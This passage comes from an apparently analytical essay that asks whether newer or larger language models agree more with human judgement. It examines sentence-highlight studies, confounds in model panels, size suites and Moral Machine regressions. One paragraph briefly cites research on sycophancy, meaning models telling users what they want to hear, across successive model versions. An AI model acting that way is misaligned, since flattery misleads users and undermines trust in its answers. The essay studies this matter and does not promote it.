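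Researchers knew long before language models that people are inconsistent at choosing sentences. *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared people with programs that picked sentences by counting frequent words. The programs' selections varied very little, people's varied considerably more, and people and programs agreed very little with each other. The highlight study found much the same pattern in modern models 65 years later. It did not find this pattern in the older word-counting methods, whose agreement with each other was near zero after correcting for position and length.

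A companion article, *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences* (Resnick, 1961), reported low reliability between people and within the same person. Resnick concluded that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences. *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) gives the figures from this early work. Six people each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. All six agreed on an average of 1.6 sentences per article, and people matched their own earlier choices only 55% of the time.

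The first figure overstates the disagreement, because six people agreeing at once is a much harder test than two people agreeing. The 55% matters more here, because even a model with a complete picture of one person's taste would miss many of that person's choices on a given day. The highlight study can't measure this, because it has no second reading by the same person. Its closest figure, +0.239, compares two random draws from one reader's marks, and a real second reading would probably match less well.

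Inconsistency of this kind lowers the ceiling for old and new models alike, so it hides progress but doesn't create a trend. A steady change in people's standards could create one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found such a change on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, call a tie, or reject both as bad. The paper covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes rejecting both answers averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

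The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change in 2024, when most votes were cast, so people raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which answer was better.

A judge model that perfectly reproduced a 2023 voter's standard would therefore seem to agree less with people by 2024. This is less of a problem for studies that ask which of two answers is better than for studies that ask whether an answer is good enough. Harder questions could still explain some of the rise, since the data include difficulty labels but not the questions themselves. Chen and colleagues also identify voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people.

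### Annotators who use language models

If annotators ask a chatbot for their answers, a study meant to compare models with people partly compares models with models. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 participants and found model-assisted responses in under 10% of cases on the recruitment platform Prolific and over 80% on another, Mechanical Turk. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) concludes, as its title indicates, that the practice is uncommon.

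*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written responses, 44 had noticed language-model use in their data. The number whose data contained it is probably higher, because researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often (60%) and no detection method is reliable. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

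Most of this evidence concerns written answers. Choosing a label takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so annotators have less reason to use a model for it. Researchers can also block copying and pasting, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* did with its crowd workers. Xu and Malkin found that countermeasures reduced the use of models but did not necessarily improve the data.

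Showing annotators a model's suggestions can greatly increase their agreement with it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by a model. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who worked alone and 0.79 against people who saw its suggestions. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

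The human baseline can therefore rise along with the model's score, and comparing the two may not reveal the problem. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44 against the people who had worked alone but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so annotators who copied GPT-4 would probably also have raised Llama's score. If annotators in 2026 rely on current chatbots, their labels will tend to favour models that resemble those chatbots, which are more likely to be recent ones.

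This experiment deliberately showed suggestions to every assisted annotator, so contamination in ordinary studies should usually be milder. The reader highlights are also less likely to be contaminated, because nobody pays those readers to finish a task quickly. The Moral Machine's human decisions predate today's chatbots, so annotators' use of chatbots can't explain a trend measured against that data.

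## The rise from 2024 to 2026 models and why its cause cannot be read off

The reader highlights are a fairly steady target, and newer models do score higher against them. Nakayashiki and Watanabe report these figures for the oldest and newest models in their panel:

| Excess agreement | 2024 models | 2026 models | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With readers | +0.013 | +0.037 | 0.024 | 2.9 |
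| With other models from the same year | +0.056 | +0.178 | 0.122 | 3.2 |

Models' agreement with readers and with each other grew by similar ratios but different amounts. In the median document, the 2026 models share a third of a sentence more with a reader than the 2024 models did, and 1.7 sentences more with each other. Two 2024 models agreed 1.4 times as much as two readers do, and two 2026 models agreed 4.4 times as much. Agreement with readers rose from about a quarter of the estimated ceiling to about two thirds.

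In an earlier version of the paper, Nakayashiki and Watanabe claimed that greater capability increases a model's agreement with other models but not with readers. They have retracted this because agreement with readers also rises, by nearly the same factor. They call this rise "suggestive" because they can't separate a model's generation from its size and weight regime in their panel.

### The make-up of the panel

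Nakayashiki and Watanabe chose models to cover many vendors, countries, years and sizes, and both open and closed weights, but they did not balance these factors against each other. Of the five models from 2024, one is closed, four are open, and none is a frontier model. Of the six from 2026, five are closed, one is open, and three are frontier models.

That leaves seven of the 18 arms for 2025. The published pair counts imply that two were closed and five were open, and that three of the seven were frontier models. Since *n* models make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, five open models make 10 pairs and two closed models make one, which fits the reported range of 1 to 10 pairs per cell. The frontier count is less certain. If that range covers only the four cells whose scores the paper quotes, one of them must hold a single pair. It could only be the 2025 frontier cell, which would then contain two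 models instead of three.

| Year | Closed | Open | Frontier (closed or open) | Pairs of two closed models | Pairs of two open models | Pairs of two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2026 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Comparing 2024 and 2026 models within one group is almost impossible with this panel. It has only one closed model from 2024, only one open model from 2026, and no frontier models from 2024.

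Agreement between models is even harder to compare across years, because this requires at least two models of the same kind in each year. None of the 10 pairs from 2024 has two closed models, and none of the 15 pairs from 2026 has two open ones. The rise from +0.056 to +0.178 therefore mostly compares open pairs with closed pairs.

The one open model from 2026 is almost certainly Granite 4.1 8B, released on 29 April 2026 according to its model card, IBM's *Granite-4.1-8B* (2026). It agrees with readers less than any other arm in the panel, including all four open models from 2024. Among open models alone, agreement with readers therefore falls from 2024 to 2026, in the same data that show the rise. Granite has only 8 billion parameters, so this fall is poor evidence that newer open models agree less with readers.

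### How the panel alone could produce the rise

Here is an invented example. Suppose open models always score 0.006 with readers and closed models always score 0.043, whatever year they come from. The averages would then be:

- 2024: (1 × 0.043 + 4 × 0.006) / 5 = 0.013
- 2026: (5 × 0.043 + 1 × 0.006) / 6 = 0.037

These match the published figures, although no model in the example is better than an older model of the same kind. The example is plausible because Granite's real score is 0.006, and if the six models from 2026 average 0.037, the other five must average 0.043.

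Other invented histories fit the two averages equally well:

| Invented history | Closed, 2024 | Open, 2024 | Closed, 2026 | Open, 2026 | Average, 2024 | Average, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weight regime matters | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Only the year matters | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Both kinds of model get worse | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.037 |

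In the last row, the overall average nearly triples even though the averages for closed and open models both fall, because the panel shifts from mostly open models to mostly closed ones (Simpson's paradox).

All of these rows simplify the real scores. DeepSeek v3.1, an open model from 2025, scored +0.021, so open models do not all score 0.006. "Closed" in the first row only stands in for other differences, such as size or training. The example still shows that the two averages alone are no evidence that a 2026 model agrees with readers more than a 2024 model of the same kind.

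### Ten pairs from five models

The 10 pairs come from only five models, and each model appears in four of them, so a single model can have a large effect on the average. Suppose that four models agree with each other at 0.12, while the fifth fails the task and agrees with none of them beyond chance. The average over the 10 pairs is then 0.072. Replacing the fifth model with one that behaves like the other four raises the average to 0.12, a gain of two thirds.

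Four models in the panel failed part of the task. Besides Llama 3.1 8B, three others (Nemotron, Phi-4 and Granite) returned the sentences in their original order on 12% to 16% of documents. Each of the four lowers agreement in every pair that includes it.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe computed the study's confidence intervals by resampling the websites that the documents came from, so the intervals describe how much the scores might change with other documents. They don't cover how much the trend might change with other models, for which the evidence is five models from 2024 and six from 2026.

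### Two correlations that cannot rank the causes

Nakayashiki and Watanabe report that agreement between models has a correlation of 0.56 with generation and 0.42 with size tier. Each correlation also includes the effect of anything that changes along with the variable, and the newer models in this panel are more often the frontier ones. The larger correlation therefore doesn't show that generation matters more than size.

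Release year is also exact, while "small" and "frontier" are rough labels for size, so they correlate less with the outcome than size itself does.

In another invented example, the amount of computation used in training is the only thing that affects agreement. It correlates at 0.8 with agreement, 0.7 with release year and 0.53 with the size label, and neither year nor label has any other connection to agreement. The correlation with agreement is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for year and 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.42 for the label. Both match the published figures, even though release date itself has no effect on agreement in this example.

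### Rises within open models and within frontier models

Nakayashiki and Watanabe also compared years within two strata. Open models' agreement with each other rose from +0.046 in 2024 to +0.094 in 2025, and frontier models' rose from +0.104 in 2025 to +0.222 in 2026. Both figures roughly doubled in a year, which is the study's best evidence that the shift from open to closed models does not explain the whole rise.

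I̶t is still weak evidence, and not only because the cells are so small.

Each comparison holds one factor fixed and lets the others vary. The open models of 2025 may be larger than those of 2024. If three of the 2025 arms were frontier models, at least one was open, because only two arms from that year were closed. The frontier models of 2026 were all closed, assuming the year's one open model is Granite. So the frontier comparison may also include a shift from open to closed models.

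Both results also concern agreement between models, not agreement with readers. If every model began to choose the sentence just before the one readers prefer, models would agree with each other more and with readers less.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers, but only 31% of people's first answers in a published set of norms. Across the 20 categories with human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. The comparison isn't exact, because the human norms come from US undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. But the gap is large enough to show that models can be very alike without resembling the spread of human answers.

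### Steadier answers, vendors and routing

Newer models might also agree more with everyone because their answers vary less from run to run. Nakayashiki and Watanabe gave some models the same prompt twice. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with its own second answer at +0.101, and GPT-5.4 agreed with its own at +0.272. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, agreed with each other twice as much as GPT-4o agreed with itself.

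Random variation in a model's choices lowers its agreement with both readers and other models. A model that became more consistent without changing its underlying preferences would therefore agree more with both, which matches the trend. Two models are too few to say how much of the rise this explains, and the greater consistency would itself need a cause, such as size or post-training.

The mix of vendors looks less important. Nakayashiki and Watanabe predicted that three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 would agree with each other at +0.250 or more. Their median agreement was +0.204, almost the same as the +0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. If models from one company are no more alike than models from different companies, changing which companies are in the panel should have little effect on the average.

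The researchers accessed the open models through an intermediary service and the closed ones directly, which could have affected the scores. A paired comparison of the two routes found a difference of only −0.003.

### Capability and similar mistakes

Larger studies also find that some models are more alike than others, but they mostly sort models by capability instead of release date. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The paper therefore corrects for accuracy with a score that has the same form as kappa. Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they give to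 each option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 60% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.41. If they pick the same option 60% of the time, the score is about 0.32.

Goel and colleagues split the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty probably explains little of this trend. Strong models fail mainly on hard questions, which might have one especially tempting wrong answer, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Goel and colleagues leave the cause of the trend open.

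Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate and a shared architecture added 7.6. The rate was still higher for more accurate pairs after the researchers accounted for developer, architecture and size.

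The effect of a shared developer seems to conflict with the GPT-5.6 result. But the effect was smaller on the first leaderboard, at 2.2 points, and three variants of one model are a very small sample. Choosing important sentences is also a different task from answering questions with a correct answer.

Both studies make the rise in agreement between the highlight models more believable, because newer models are usually more capable. They provide much less support for the rise in agreement with readers, because matching another model's mistake on an exam question is weak evidence of which sentences a person would mark. Neither study shows that a newer model is more like its contemporaries than an older one of equal capability.

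Parikh tested release order directly, using a score that falls as a model's answers become more typical of the whole panel. Across 58 models from six vendors' lines, later releases in a line tended to score lower (correlation −0.27, p = 0.042). Because vendors alternate between releasing small models and flagships, Parikh also compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships. The correlation then shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42).

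The average also combines different vendor trends. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen lines became more typical over time, as did Claude until its fifth generation, when several models became less typical again. Without Claude, the correlation is −0.40 even with the tiers separated, but Parikh chose to exclude Claude after seeing the results. Separating the tiers can remove more than half of an apparent generation trend, as it did in this panel, which is more than three times the size of the highlight study's.

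### Four later models from one vendor

The four OpenAI models that Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested after their main analysis avoid some of these problems. They share a vendor, all have closed weights, and the researchers put them in the same size tier. The researchers predicted that agreement would rise with release date.

| Model | Agreement with readers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.036 | 0.026 to 0.047 |
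| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.029 | 0.019 to 0.039 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.042 | 0.032 to 0.051 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.042 | 0.030 to 0.054 |

The predicted rise did not appear. GPT-5.4, the oldest model in the sequence, scored +0.032 in the main analysis, within the range of the newer models' scores. Agreement with GPT-5.4 ranged from +0.187 to +0.234 and did not follow release order either.

According to Parikh, OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 variants on the same day, so release date can't explain the 0.013 difference between Luna and the other two. That difference is as large as the whole range in the table. Parikh also calls the variants tiers, so they may differ in size. Averaging the three gives a sequence of +0.032, +0.036 and +0.038, but these steps are far smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

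We should expect a flat result over a few months even if the two-year trend is real. A rise of 0.024 in two years is about 0.001 a month, or 0.004 in four months, while the interval around each model's score is about 0.02 wide. The test could have detected a sudden jump, but not steady progress at the earlier rate. These models also started closer to the ceiling than the 2024 group, so they had less room to improve.

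Models may also improve more between major versions than between smaller updates. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compares successive models on undesirable traits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Between major versions, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. Between smaller updates, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, it scored lower in only 12 of 22, about what chance would produce. All the OpenAI models in the highlight follow-up are updates within the GPT-5 line. These results apply only loosely to highlighting, because the traits are unrelated to it and some of the comparisons mix tiers, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Haiku 4.5.

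A sequence from another vendor covers a somewhat longer period and also shows no steady rise. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports how well three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, released between April and December 2024, reproduced patterns in human survey data. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each got the direction right on 13 of 14 test pairs. Llama 3.3, the newest, got 10 right and had the weakest correlation with the human results and the largest average error. With only 14 pairs, the apparent decline could easily be noise. Qwen3.8 27B, included for reference, scored 71% on the same pairs but 83% on the full set.

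## The part played by model size

OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of the GPT-5 models in that sequence, so outsiders can't tell how much size contributed to their scores. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need a suite, which is a set of models that one developer trained on the same text by the same method, changing little besides the number of parameters. Much of the research uses two suites. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Meta's OPT ranges from 125 million to 175 billion. Both consist of base models from 2022 and 2023, which are weak by current standards, but the models within each suite share training data, which is rarely true of a panel of commercial models.

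### Larger models are better judges of grammar

*What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) compared both suites with human ratings of 1,450 sentences from a linguistics journal. American English speakers had rated how acceptable each sentence sounded, from 1 to 7. They gave "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" a high rating and "It seems a cat to be in the tree" a low one.

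Base models are unreliable at answering questions, so the researchers worked out a rating from the probability that a model gives to the sentence. Raw probability is a poor guide because long sentences and sentences with rare words are improbable even when they are perfectly grammatical. The score corrects for both:

score = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

Here p is the log probability the model assigns to the sentence, u is the log probability the sentence would have if each word were drawn independently at its usual frequency, and ℓ is the sentence's length. The researchers fitted β and γ to the human ratings separately for each model.

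| Pythia model | Correlation with human ratings | Correction for word frequency (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.375 | 0.892 |
| 160 million | 0.569 | 0.830 |
| 1 billion | 0.645 | 0.699 |
| 12 billion | 0.664 | 0.645 |

Larger models agree more with human judgement, but the gains shrink quickly. In Pythia, going from 14 to 160 million parameters adds 0.194 to the correlation, while going from 1 to 12 billion adds only 0.019. OPT improves less overall, from 0.606 at 125 million parameters to 0.653 at 30 billion, because its small models are already better than Pythia's.

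The gains shrink even though the models' correlations with human ratings could still rise. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.860. They treat this as the upper limit, but the true limit is higher because averaging all the raters gives a less noisy result than averaging half of them. A perfect predictor of the typical rating would correlate with the full average at about 0.96.

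In the upper part of the range, size improves the fit only when the correction uses fitted values of β and γ. An older version of the score fixes β at 1 and γ at 0 for every model. With those values, Pythia's 410-million and 12-billion models fit the ratings about equally well, with squared errors of 677.4 and 677.6. With fitted values, the error falls from 525.1 for the smaller model to 498.8 for the larger one. The fixed correction hid the improvement in large models because it subtracts too much for word frequency, and the excess is greatest for those models.

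Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way larger models handle rare words. The name of a chemical compound, for example, is rare in general but quite likely in a chemistry article. Larger models are better at using context to predict such words, so a rare word reduces the probability they assign to a sentence by less. Rare words also have little effect on how people rate a sentence.

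### The same skill spoils predictions of reading time

People spend longer reading words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a model by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and test how well surprisal predicts reading times. In the 2010s, surprisal from better language models generally predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2023) showed in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* that this trend had reversed.

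The study used data from 181 people reading stories one word at a time and the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. For each of 17 models from three families, including OPT, it measured how much surprisal improved a regression that already included features such as word length. In every family, surprisal from the smallest model improved the regression most, and the improvement shrank with each larger model.

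Both studies included the OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Among these, the larger models match human ratings of sentences more closely and human reading times less closely.

The errors were concentrated on nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model is nearly certain that "Presley" comes next, so its surprisal implies that people will read the word quickly, but people tend to slow down at names. Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text, which contains far more than anyone could read. Being better at predicting rare words therefore improves a model's next-word prediction but makes its estimates of human reading times worse.

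*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers an explanation based on timing. A reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than 250 milliseconds, and the eyes need part of that time to prepare their next movement. The reader has to move on before fully working out how the word fits the context, so reading time should mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how often the word follows the previous one. Larger models rely less on such statistics.

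To test this, they compared three model suites, at many points in training, with two English reading datasets. The more a model's surprisal resembled statistics for pairs of words, the better it matched reading times, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. Many of the data points are successive snapshots of the same model, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The pattern fits the explanation, but other features of a model also change during training.

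### Longer training can have the same effect as size

For Pythia models of every size, the match with reading times peaks after about 2 billion tokens of training and then declines, although training continues to 300 billion tokens and the models keep getting better at predicting text. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tested whether the peak always comes at about 2 billion tokens. They trained small models with different batch sizes, and the peak came after very different amounts of text. On three of the four reading datasets, it came at about the time the model developed specialised attention heads, such as those that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again.

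It's less clear that these heads cause the decline. Switching off heads one at a time produced no correlation that stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. Penalising the model during training for developing such heads reduced the decline on several datasets, but often didn't stop it.

The peak matters for comparisons between generations, whatever its cause. Two models with the same number of parameters can agree with human judgement to different degrees just because one trained for longer. Newer models have usually trained for longer, and matching models on parameters doesn't remove this difference.

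### The direction also depends on the text and the measurement

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, built a Chinese version of Pythia, with five sizes trained on the same 30 billion tokens. They tested it on three sets of eye movements. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time spent on each word:

| What people read | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
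|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detective novel | 1216 | 2219 | 2506 | 2610 | 2642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The rows are not comparable with each other, because the figures grow with the amount of data, but the trends within them differ. The largest model is the best predictor for the novel and by far the worst for the encyclopedia passages. For the news reports, the trend depends on the measure, since the fit to total reading time rises slightly from the smallest model to the largest, while the fit to the duration of the first glance falls by 42%.

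Genre is an obvious possible explanation, but Zhu and colleagues have only one novel, which differs from the other texts in many ways. There is also some evidence against this explanation. One of the English datasets that Michaelov and Levy used comes from people reading the same Agatha Christie novel in the original. The models closest to simple word statistics predicted reading times best on that dataset, but worst in Chinese.

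Researchers also choose where in the model to take the measurement. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can turn the contents of a middle layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped early. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) did this with 21 models in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* and found that the inner layers of larger models predicted human responses at least as well as smaller models did.

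The best layer depended on the task. For eye movements over newspaper text, layers near the middle improved the prediction by an average of 17.4, compared with 10.4 for layers near the end. Layers near the end did better in a slower task where people choose which of two words continues a sentence (31.8, compared with 8.2 near the middle). Larger models have more layers, so picking each model's best layer gives the larger ones more chances of a high score. For anyone comparing models as products, only the final output matters.

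Results from brain data are also mixed. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found that predictions worsened as model size increased. But *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), which compared brain activity with models' internal activity instead of their surprisal, found that similarity rose with size. The correlation between size and similarity was 0.90 across five Gemma 3 models and 0.89 across six Qwen2.5 models.

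Sometimes size makes no clear difference. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that the uncertainty gap between base models and human writers hardly changed with size, though the extra gap added by post-training was smaller in larger models. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic effect of size within three model families. That study measured the models' answers, not their agreement with people. With only three or four sizes per family, it would also have missed a small effect.

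So larger models agree more with people on some human responses but not on others. None of these studies had people judge which sentences are important, so we can't infer from them whether larger models should agree more or less with the reader highlights.

### Moral choices and what the distance means

Few developers release a full suite, and no commercial developer does so for its best models, so researchers studying current models usually have to pool models from different families. As *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* notes, pooling confounds parameter count with differences in data, architecture and tokenization. Researchers usually try to separate these effects with regression, and the two Moral Machine studies show what it can and can't do.

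In both studies, D is the distance between a model's nine preferences and the human ones. Each preference runs from −1 to 1. People score about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, 0.5 for the young over the old, and 0.1 for women over men. With human scores rounded like these, a model that decided by coin toss would have a D of roughly 1.1.

Part of GPT-4's distance from people comes from preferences that match theirs in direction but are stronger. It scored above 0.9 both for sparing humans over pets and for sparing the larger group, while people score about 0.6 on each. These two differences account for more than a third of the squared distance for a version of GPT-4 at a distance of 0.7.

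### Updates at the same size

bin Ahmad and Takemoto compared several lines of models whose nominal size stayed about the same from one version to the next:

| Line | Versions, oldest first | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1, 1.1, 2 | 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 |
| Llama, 7 to 8 billion | 2, 3, 3.1 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 3, 3.1, 3.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |

Only one of these six updates brought a model closer to people. Closed models, whose sizes are unknown, were just as inconsistent. GPT-4 reached 0.6 in January 2024 and was back at 0.8 in April. Claude Sonnet went from 1.2 to 0.9 and then to 1.0.

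The first Gemma model's choices were about as far from people's as coin tosses would be. The third model's were much further away, which is only possible if it has definite preferences that conflict with human ones. It preferred to save the smaller group, scoring −0.4 where people score about 0.7, and this difference accounts for about 30% of its squared distance from people. The model doesn't seem to have simply misread the question, because it preferred humans to pets about as strongly as people do. Llama 3.1 8B also preferred the smaller group.

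In these comparisons, newer models did not reliably agree more with human judgement than older models of the same size. This is the study's closest test of that question, but it covers only a few lines of models up to the end of 2024, and each update changed both the data and the training method.

The pattern was clearer for size, as larger open models tended to be closer to people (rank correlation between size and distance −0.54, p = 0.0076). Llama 3.2 was among the exceptions, with its 1-billion-parameter model at a distance of 1.2 and its 3-billion-parameter model at 1.5. But 1.2 is close to the coin-toss figure, so the smaller model may have scored better only because its preferences were weaker.

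Size may also explain why closed models did better than open ones. The median distance was 0.9 for closed models and 1.2 for open ones (p = 0.011). When the researchers kept only open models above 10 billion parameters, the open median also fell to 0.9 (p = 0.92). A high p-value in a small sample doesn't prove that the groups are equal, but the result suggests that much of the gap came from small open models. They could also account for much of the rise in the highlight panel.

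### Seventy-five configurations and four regressions

Takemoto's later study covers 75 configurations, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and the same model with it off as two. Distance fell with size S according to a power law:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. At this rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounts for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50), so two models of the same size can still differ widely in how close they are to people.

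To check whether something else explained the pattern, Takemoto fitted four regressions, each adding one term to the one before. The last is:

log₁₀ D = a + b₁ log₁₀ S + b₂ (release date in years) + b₃ (reasoning) + b₄ (log₁₀ S × reasoning) + family effects

"Reasoning" is 1 for reasoning configurations and 0 for the rest. A likelihood ratio test checks whether each new term improves the fit by more than chance would.

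| Regression | What it includes | χ² for the added term | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size | | |
| 2 | Size, date | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 3 | Size, date, reasoning | 7.24 | 0.007 |
| 4 | Size, date, reasoning, size × reasoning | 5.05 | 0.025 |

Reasoning brings models closer to human judgement, especially small models. The fourth regression implies that reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion.

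Release date appears to add nothing in the second regression, which controls for model size but not reasoning (p = 0.76). In the discussion, Takemoto mistakenly reports this value as the result after controlling for both. With reasoning included, the p-value for date is 0.150.

### What the date coefficient allows

A p-value of 0.150 still isn't significant, but it would be wrong to read it as "no effect". The range of effects that fit the data tells us more. In the full regression the coefficient for date is 0.033, with a standard error of 0.023. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way:

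0.033 ± 2.00 × 0.023 = −0.013 to 0.079

These figures are changes in the base-10 logarithm of the distance, so raising 10 to the power of each one converts it to a percentage change. The best estimate is that, for models of a given size, the distance from people grows by about 8% a year, with an interval from about a 3% decrease to a 20% increase.

If the regression is right, rapid improvement at equal size is unlikely, but a substantial decline is still possible. An increase of 20% a year would be large enough to cancel the benefit of making a model about four and a half times as large.

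The estimate depends on how we treat reasoning, because reasoning models arrived late in the period. When the regression leaves reasoning out, the date coefficient falls from 0.034 to 0.010, since later models get credit for the benefits of reasoning. For ordinary regression the link is exact:

coefficient without reasoning = coefficient with reasoning + (effect of reasoning × yearly rise in the share of reasoning models)

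Takemoto's regressions are slightly more complicated, but the figures from the second and third give 0.010 ≈ 0.034 − 0.074 × 0.32, which means that the share of configurations that use reasoning rose by about 32 percentage points a year.

Which coefficient to use depends on the question. Someone who counts reasoning as part of what makes newer models better should leave it out of the regression, because adjusting for it removes the progress that came through reasoning. The interval then runs from about 8% closer each year to 14% further away. Reasoning should stay in the regression if the question is whether anything besides size and reasoning has changed.

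Takemoto also removed the effect of size from the distances and found no correlation between the remainder and release date (0.047, p = 0.69). This check adds little because it uses the same 75 configurations and again leaves out reasoning.

### Reasons to trust the interval less

The interval is only as good as the regression behind it, and several features of the data suggest that the real uncertainty is larger.

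Takemoto used published size estimates for closed models. If those estimates are too high for the recent models, the regression predicts that these models will be closer to human judgement than their true sizes imply, and it treats the gap between prediction and result as an effect of release date. This error alone could produce a positive date coefficient. Even an official parameter count can be misleading, because some recent models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token.

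The evidence for family effects is also weak. The regression groups models into DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other". Because GPT and Claude are both in "Other", the regression can't separate the effect of OpenAI's training from that of Anthropic's, or closed models from the open ones in that group.

The regression gives each family its own starting level and its own size effect, and estimates the correlation between the two. The estimate is −1.00, which would mean that a family's starting level exactly determines its size effect. That isn't credible, and an estimate at the limit of the possible range usually means that the regression is too complicated for the data, which is unsurprising with five families.

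The regression treats date more simply, assuming that each year has the same effect in every family. The updates in the earlier study make that doubtful, since Claude Sonnet moved closer to human judgement while the small Gemma models moved further away. If families change at different rates, the 75 configurations provide less information about the average rate than the regression assumes, and the interval of −0.013 to 0.079 is too narrow. Letting the effect of date vary by family would be more realistic, but five families are too few to estimate that variation well.

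### Correlated predictors and narrow ranges

Newer models tend to be larger, and a regression has trouble separating two things that rise together. If every new model were also bigger by the same factor, it couldn't separate them at all. The formula for the standard error of a coefficient in an ordinary regression shows how much this matters:

standard error = σ / (s √(n − 1)) × √(1 / (1 − R²))

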